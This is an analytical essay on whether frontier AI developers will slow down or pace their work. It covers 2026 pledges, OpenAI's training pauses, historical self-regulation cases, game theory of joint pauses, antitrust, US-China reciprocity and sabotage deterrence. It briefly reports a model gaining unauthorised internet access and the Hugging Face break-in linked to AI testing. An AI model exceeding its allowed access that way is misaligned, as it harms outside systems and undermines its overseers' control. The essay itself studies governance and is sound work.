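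Two more pledges followed within ten weeks. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on November 9. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives each company wide discretion. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed. Neither the United States nor China is among the governments listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

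The Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4 after King Charles invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland, are more general still. They call for prudence at the frontier and for human accountability. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes participants from these companies only as contributors, and adds that the principles aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Because it is unclear which companies have committed to the principles, it is hard to say whether any of them has broken a commitment.

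### When developers have held back

Companies have sometimes stopped work without a law or treaty requiring it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

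These pauses are the best evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up time for safety when nobody can force it to. Every day without training leaves very expensive chips idle or doing less valuable work while competitors keep training. OpenAI was still in the second pause when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord, which doesn't require any company to pause.

The two pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, since together they lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI was responding to specific faults that it knew how to fix, and to a scandal that had already brought lawsuits and might bring regulation. It also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Stopping would be harder if a model had shown no faults but might be dangerous in ways nobody could measure, and a rival was about to overtake the company. No company has yet stopped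 for months in that situation.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A wait gives staff time to find problems before a faulty model can pass them on to the next one. Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result, let alone have outsiders repeat the work. Since Lifland expects even the longer, industry-wide wait to gain only about two months, a 14-day wait at one company would probably gain very little. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

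Companies have also held back some of what their models discover. By early December, models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies told the government and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, according to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research, but the statement announced no pause. After meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported.

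Withholding a discovery is real restraint, because publishing it would have brought the companies considerable scientific credit. But a company gives up much less by withholding a discovery than by withholding a model. Withholding also follows a long tradition in computer security, in which researchers give the people responsible for a system time to repair a flaw before announcing it, and the government was watching. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If another developer's model finds the same weakness, the first two companies' secrecy will have helped only those who used the time to strengthen their systems.

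### Chemicals, reactors and recombinant DNA

AI companies have been making safety pledges for only a few years, so the record of older industries is useful. The closest match to the White House commitments is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1988. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the industry wanted to regain the public's trust. Members had to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. For more than a decade, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association had no real penalties for those who didn't.

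King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution by checking if its members improved faster than firms that hadn't joined. American law had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987, and King and Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

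They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more for their size were also more likely to join, perhaps because they needed a good reputation more. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, firms could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. Their comparison can't account for every other difference between members and non-members, but later work using a different method produced a similar result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

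The same two economists, however, estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies seem to have used the programme's advice when it saved them money. This suggests that AI pledges will work better against models that damage their developer's own systems than against dangers to everybody else.

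The nuclear industry did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear reactor joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of peers whose opinion he can't dismiss. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

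Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two per reactor a year by the early 1990s. INPO can't take full credit for the decline, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period. Every utility also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked on most utilities, but the most stubborn one changed only after a government agency closed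 its plant.

For a short time, molecular biologists limited their own research without a regulator. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the experiments became more dangerous. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, so a scientist who broke them could lose funding.

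The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment that only a small number of laboratories could do. Little money was at stake, since the first biotechnology companies were just getting started. In *Meetings that Changed the World*, Berg (2008) thought it had helped that the scientists worked in public institutions and could speak freely, and that the growth of commercial research would make such a moratorium harder to repeat.

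| | Who could see a breach? | What could it cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | The public, through reports required by law | Very little | Members did worse than non-members |
| Responsible Care, accidents | The company and often the public | Damage to the company's own plant and staff | Fewer accidents |
| INPO | Expert inspectors and rival executives | Standing, insurance costs and, through the NRC, the plant itself | Large improvement, partly due to the NRC |
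| Moratorium on recombinant DNA | Other scientists in a small field | Reputation, and later grants | Apparently complete compliance for seven months |

The successful schemes either had someone who both noticed poor conduct and could penalize it, or asked people to give up very little. Public disclosure doesn't explain the difference between these cases. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, yet members of Responsible Care still lagged behind, while INPO succeeded with grades that the public never saw. These cases are a reason to doubt that the transparency Wang and colleagues recommend would be enough by itself, though it would show who was breaking a promise.

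The 2023 commitments were weak by both of these standards, and the White House Accord fixes part of the problem. Auditors who understand the technology may notice what the public can't, much as INPO's inspectors do. But their reports will go to the company's own directors, and no outside body has to act on them. Most nuclear utilities were also local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another, whereas frontier AI developers would be giving information to direct competitors.

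AI companies are somewhat vulnerable to each other's accidents. OpenAI's accident led to calls for new rules that would bind all of them, and a worse one might shut down the whole industry for a time. That gives each company a reason to care how the others behave, but the reason is only as strong as the threat of government action. Nuclear utilities took INPO seriously because the NRC could shut down a reactor the next day. Trump has told AI companies to police themselves and still opposes federal legislation, so a company that neglects the accord currently has much less to fear.

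## Reciprocity between companies and between states

A company that neglects the White House Accord has little to fear from the government, but its competitors could respond. They might stay careful only as long as the company is careful too, or offer to match each safety measure it adopts. This reciprocity has worked for measures that are fairly cheap and easy to see, such as letting outside evaluators in. No group of frontier developers has yet used it to slow down together.

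### Who goes first

The simplest approach is *matching*, in which one company takes a step and hopes that others will copy it. The first company bears the disadvantages of the step even if no one follows, so matching is most attractive when those disadvantages are small.

A conditional commitment removes that risk, because the company acts only if named others do. But if Anthropic promises to slow down once OpenAI has, and OpenAI promises to slow down once Anthropic has, both can keep their promises by never slowing down. A useful promise must also specify what counts as slowing down, who decides whether a rival has done it, and how soon the company must follow. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, but that statement leaves most of these details open.

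An *assurance contract* lets all parties commit at once. Each party signs a promise that becomes binding on all signatories once enough have signed. Crowdfunding sites use this method when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding goal, and some treaties use it too. Governments agreed in 1997 that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including enough rich countries to account for 55 percent of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, only Russia could bring the total above 55 percent. A party that knows its signature is essential can demand concessions in return, and Russia won European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization before it ratified in 2004.

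### Four labs and a threshold of three

Suppose four labs each decide whether to slow down. A lab that slows down loses business worth 5 but makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each of the four labs.

| Labs that slow down | Payoff to each lab that slows | Payoff to each lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | – |

A lab that pledges to slow down loses 3 if no other lab joins it. If the labs could instead sign a contract that took effect only when three had signed, the first two to sign would lose almost nothing, because both would carry on as before until a third joined. The third signature would raise each signatory's payoff from 0 to 1, so a lab would gain by signing if it expected exactly two others to sign.

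The fourth lab gets 3 if it signs and 6 if it stays out. Every lab would like to be the one left out, so they may all wait for the others and never reach three signatures. A threshold of four would solve this, since each lab would then get 3 by signing and nothing by refusing, but it would let any one lab block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has this weakness. It opened for signature in 1996 and can't take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it, and several still haven't.

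The table also assumes that a lab outside the contract doesn't take customers from the labs inside it. If it takes business worth another 2 from each of the three signatories, they each get −1 and would be better off without the contract, so one determined competitor can defeat an agreement that everyone else wants.

Poor monitoring would let a signatory cheat. If one of the three labs secretly continues at full speed, it gets 4 and the two honest labs get −1. Suppose the contract ends when the others discover the cheating, leaving everyone with 0. If the chance of discovery is d, the cheater's expected payoff is 4(1 − d). Honesty has a higher expected payoff only if d is above 75 percent. A lower chance might be enough if the labs expected to gain from many more rounds of cooperation, as in the repeated games described earlier.

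### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose a scheme in which a dangerous test result triggers a joint pause:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
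5. Developers resume the work only when their safeguards reach a certain standard.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to do so, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause whenever any model fails. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pauses.

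A company that discovers a dangerous ability has a reason to keep quiet, because stopping alone would let its rivals get ahead. Under the scheme, they would have to stop too, so the company would lose less by reporting the discovery. But the rivals would have a reason to dispute the result, because another company's test would be delaying them. A company that was far behind might welcome a failed test that stopped the leaders. A shared auditor would make both problems easier to manage. Developers that tested their own models could also avoid pausing by choosing easy tests.

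The Hugging Face break-in might have triggered a coordinated pause, but there was no agreement to pause after such a discovery. So Amodei could only urge every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

### Antitrust law

Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles to their scheme. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay better models, prosecutors or customers might treat them as a cartel. Companies can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

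A safety motive may not protect AI companies that agree to a pause from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law doesn't let companies defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is harmful. Lawyers for the AI companies could try to distinguish a pause from a ban on bidding, but few companies would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

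Courts have some reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on pace. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing that none would install it before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An agreement on pace can protect the public, but it can also shield companies from having to do better, and the text may look similar in either case.

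Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, but Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Amodei and Altman can both be right, because a company can admit evaluators or pause its own training without asking anyone, while an agreement with its rivals about how fast they will all improve their models is much riskier legally.

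The government could reduce the legal risk while still controlling how companies cooperate. During the pandemic in 2020, it sponsored an agreement that let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The agreement protected them from antitrust suits, and officials supervised their meetings. A similar agreement for AI could have an expiry date and cover only limits on dangerous development, not prices or customers. It would still require a government that wanted developers to slow down.

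### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI has made two very different promises about how it would respond to competitors. In the first, its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) that left no time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

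OpenAI's promise is unusually generous, since the company would stop competing as long as its rival was careful. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". Those agreements might now break antitrust law, because they would end competition between two of the largest AI companies. OpenAI has never invoked the promise.

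Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of OpenAI's values, in April. It acknowledged that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and promised openness about changes to its principles. It didn't mention stepping aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website afterwards and still included the promise to step aside, but it is hard to know whether the company would keep that promise.

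The second promise concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous models. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception.

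Such clauses are easy to defend when each company is considered separately, because if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on another may do little to protect the public. But the least careful company can lower everyone's standards. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards at 10 out of 10 and a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 5. One of the three might drop to 7 and still be well above the fourth, which would give the other two an excuse to lower their safeguards as well.

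OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). New monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the company's computing costs. A developer might be tempted to save that money if its competitors did less monitoring, and the framework's clause about rivals provides a justification. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking abilities (*Path to Astra*), which called for stronger safeguards. Removing the clause from the new version would make those safeguards a firmer commitment.

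### The letter of July 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, published on July 28, 2026, shows that many AI developers believe they need each other's cooperation. Its 1,224 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the petition and some signatories' reasons for signing.

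The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explains that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, but not a pause itself. Some of the difficulty is legal, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as one of the problems when he signed.

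This request was easy to sign because it bound no one. It resembles an assurance contract that has not reached its threshold, except that nobody had specified a threshold or what would happen once it was reached. The request was still useful because each company learned that senior people at its rivals shared its worries. A company has more reason to hold back if it thinks its rival wants to do the same, as the earlier game with two developers showed.

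The number of signatures may overstate how much agreement there is. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used LinkedIn for the size of each company, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers, who have more influence, were overrepresented among the signatories. But SpaceX's AI company, formerly xAI, was absent, and one large developer outside an agreement can be enough to break it.

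Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the petition for understating the danger that AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that vaguer language let people sign despite their different views of the danger. But a contract to slow down would have to replace that language with dates and measurements, and some signatories would probably not agree to them.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

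Amodei published his plan for pacing on September 12, 2026. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace, because companies can't respond to each other's conduct unless they know what it is.

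The replies came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In July, he had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release (Axios, 2026, *AI's manifesto war*). Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding.

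| | Promised without waiting for others | Left to joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | To admit embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on pace |
| Altman (OpenAI) | To admit embedded evaluators, matching Anthropic | Pacing, through action by labs and governments |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Nothing specific | The details of Amodei's plan |
| Musk (SpaceX) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

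OpenAI kept its promise to match Anthropic, at least in part. On November 16, about nine weeks later, it announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure site for the assessors, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators too. OpenAI's pilot is the clearest case so far of reciprocity changing what a frontier developer does. It may have been an easy case, because OpenAI needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face break-in and the White House Accord was pushing companies in the same direction.

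The companies have made much less progress on pace itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as collective action by the labs combined with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring, and it promises concrete proposals "soon". On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared standards. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These proposals are for everyone to accept, so they don't yet require OpenAI to slow down.

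David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who still advises the president, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the companies had only wanted regulations that suited them. The challenge is a fair test of whether they will make any sacrifice, but a poor test of whether they want a joint slowdown, because a company could sincerely want one and still refuse to go first. In the four-lab example, a lab that slows down alone loses 3, although it would gain 3 if all four slowed down.

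Amodei's condition is that American companies shouldn't slow down by more than their lead over China. Suppose they are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead will disappear after 18 months, by which time the Americans will have delayed their progress by nine months. They may have longer if Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models, since slower American progress would then slow them too. Either way, a longer slowdown would need some form of restraint by the Chinese government.

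### Reciprocal steps without a treaty

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a method for rivals who don't trust each other enough to negotiate. He called it *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT, and explained it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One country announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other promises anything, and invites the other to reciprocate in its own way. If the other reciprocates, the first country takes a larger step. If the other exploits the concession, the first country resists that particular move and then tries again.

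Osgood wanted each step to be easy to observe and small enough that the country taking it could still defend itself if its rival did nothing. Countries would keep their nuclear deterrents while they tried this, so he wasn't asking anyone to disarm on trust. The first concession lets a country learn about its rival at limited risk, because a rival that answers several concessions is more likely to be willing to cooperate than one that ignores them all.

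The most impressive test of reciprocity began on September 27, 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar withdrawals, the destruction of nuclear artillery shells and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia.

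The two sides had needed nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed that July. Bush's announcement avoided years of argument over definitions and inspections, and it led to some of the largest cuts of the nuclear age. The United States had brought the weapons home by mid-1992 and dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Russia also withdrew and destroyed thousands of warheads.

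Nobody could check how many thousands of warheads were destroyed, because the initiatives provided for no inspections. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile differed so widely that even an exact count of the destroyed warheads wouldn't have shown how many were left. In 2004, Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not fulfilled all its promises. Russia still has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, including some for its navy. It can keep them without breaking a treaty because the initiatives weren't one. The United States is also free to go back on its promises, and Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

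The promises therefore lasted best where the parties had little use for the weapons. American commanders considered nuclear artillery nearly worthless by 1991, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments wanted scattered Soviet warheads back under guard. Each side still had thousands of long-range warheads, so it would have gained little by secretly keeping some artillery shells.

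Gorbachev had tried something similar in 1985 with less success. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to follow. Seismometers could detect most tests, so the Americans could see that he was largely keeping his word. But the Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads and went on testing, which shows that a rival can see a concession and still choose not to match it. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

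### The United States and China

The two leading AI powers have begun with very small steps. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, but neither has much reason to want an AI to start a nuclear war. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in November.

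A hotline is easy to accept because it doesn't limit anyone's development. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid or military network in the other, a hotline could prevent a war by letting the responsible government explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The Hugging Face break-in shows the need for a hotline, but also that the responsible side may not know at first that its AI was involved. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the White House might have had nothing useful to report during those days.

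A hotline also depends on Chinese leaders answering it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline works best if both sides use it for minor incidents first, in keeping with Osgood's method. Washington could report a real accident involving an American model and invite Beijing to share one of its own. Each report would reveal an embarrassing failure but give away little about how to build a better model.

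Amodei describes a series of increasingly difficult agreements. According to ABC News, the easiest would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require each side to test models for certain dangers before releasing them, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compares this limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country able to deter the other.

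The comparison fits the purpose of the limit but not how it would be checked. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas a speed limit on AI research applies to work inside data centres. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking China's cooperation. The controls may be justified because they protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible, but they could make the offer look to Beijing like an attempt to freeze the race while the United States is winning. By Osgood's reasoning, it would help if Washington also gave up something it could safely lose.

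*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a different kind of concession. It examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use AI to destroy their governments, even if it built AI powerful enough to dominate them. Such a promise might prevent a desperate rival from attacking first, and it need not slow American development.

It is difficult to make the promise believable because power may change what a country wants. Ordinarily, a government that breaks its word loses trust, and other countries can punish it later. A government with overwhelming power might not care. Elections add another problem because today's president can't guarantee what the next one will do. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

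A government can't prove its good intentions by spending a large sum up front. If the United States did this to show that it is peaceful, an aggressive government in its place would be at least as willing to pay, because avoiding an attack would give it the chance to dominate everyone later. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is better in theory, but it would have to exceed the value of dominating the world.

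Patell and Guest would combine several weaker measures. American diplomats could keep explaining their country's aims and find out whether rivals believe them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The US government could change its internal procedures to make misuse harder. Each measure has gaps. For example, users can often get around a model's training, and a model that refuses to attack a foreign government might still help design its own successor or a new weapon.

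These measures might be enough because a rival will be unsure about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 40 percent chance that it would use its power to destroy their government. Multiplied together, these give a 10 percent risk. If American restraint cuts the 40 percent to 20, the risk falls to 5 percent, which may be too low to justify attacking a nuclear power. Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would probably fail if the rival were certain that the United States would gain dominance and wanted to use it.

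### Deterrence by sabotage

Reciprocity can also take the form of a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain complete dominance. Because each side knows this, they argue, neither should try. They call this form of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

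The sabotage might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that ruin a training run. If those failed, a state could attack power supplies or computers openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each level of attack, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing more inspection of one another's projects.

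This arrangement is attractive because it requires very little trust. A state needn't believe its rival's promises if it can stop the rival's project. The threat also comes from the state that would suffer most from losing the race, so it may be more believable than a threat from an international body with no stake. A state that fears sabotage might accept inspectors to show that its data centres aren't running anything a rival would want to attack.

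In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can absorb an attack and then retaliate, so it can wait until it is sure what has happened. Under MAIM, a country must attack before its rival succeeds, based on what it thinks the rival is about to do. Sabotage may also only delay a project, especially if the developer has copies of the model elsewhere. An attack on a data centre could also start a wider war.

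Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the evidence a state would need to justify attacking a rival. Spies can see large data centres, but an important advance might come from a new method that needs fewer chips. A state could miss such an advance, or attack a rival that hadn't made one. If each of two states had a 3 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had made such an advance, and attacked whenever it did, the chance of at least one unjustified attack in ten years would be about 46 percent.

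Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information, as it did during the Cold War, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by discussing their red lines. One possible red line is the start of fully automated AI research, which would be hard to hide from good spies because it would involve large data centres and many people. A developer that thinks sabotage is likely has less reason to invest in a bid for dominance, even if it isn't sure it would be caught.

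These replies are reasonable for a huge, sudden project that everyone agrees is dangerous, but less convincing for the gradual automation already under way. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no foreign government has publicly treated this as a reason to attack. If each further step is small, a state may never find the right moment to act, or may act when its rival doesn't expect it. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about whether anyone would strike. They place Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect a high risk of preventive attack, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other.

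Hendrycks and Khoja's main argument for deterrence is that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. A government might try both deterrence and trust-building, but the two can interfere with each other. Preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres means breaking into its networks in advance, and if the rival discovers the intrusion, it is unlikely to believe much that the same government says over a hotline.

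## Making safety pay for the developer

A developer that profits from being careful has a reason to be careful even without a treaty or a threat of sabotage. Safety might help it attract staff and customers, avoid lawsuits, or keep its own executives alive. A promise to share the gains might also make it less eager to build advanced AI first, though none of these incentives encourages every kind of caution.

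### Reputation

Amodei's *race to the top* depends on reputation. In it, developers copy the responsible practices that help their rivals recruit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of such a practice. He compares the resulting pressure on rivals to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

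A developer can benefit from a reputation for safety when outsiders can see its safety practices and those practices cost less than the talent they attract. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that top AI engineers command salaries of eight or nine figures. A company might therefore spend $20 million a year on a safety practice if the practice helped it recruit one or two of them. It is much less likely to delay a model and give up billions in sales. Precautions that it must keep secret also don't help it recruit.

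Mowshowitz points out that recruits may exaggerate too, since someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to fit in. This could give rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about the practice, though he thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which encourages other companies to join both races.

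Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could then pursue this strategy from second place, and that speeding up the field isn't worth it if Anthropic's own standards are far too low. The disagreement depends on how much safer and how much faster Anthropic makes its rivals, and neither writer measures these effects. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, while Mowshowitz finds the record mixed.

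Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that a company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and his proposals would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

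In September, Karpf charged that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That charge is weaker since November, when Amodei proposed letting the government block a model's training. A rule may also be good even if it suits the company proposing it. But Karpf's argument is a strong reason to have someone other than that company write the rule's details and pay the evaluators.

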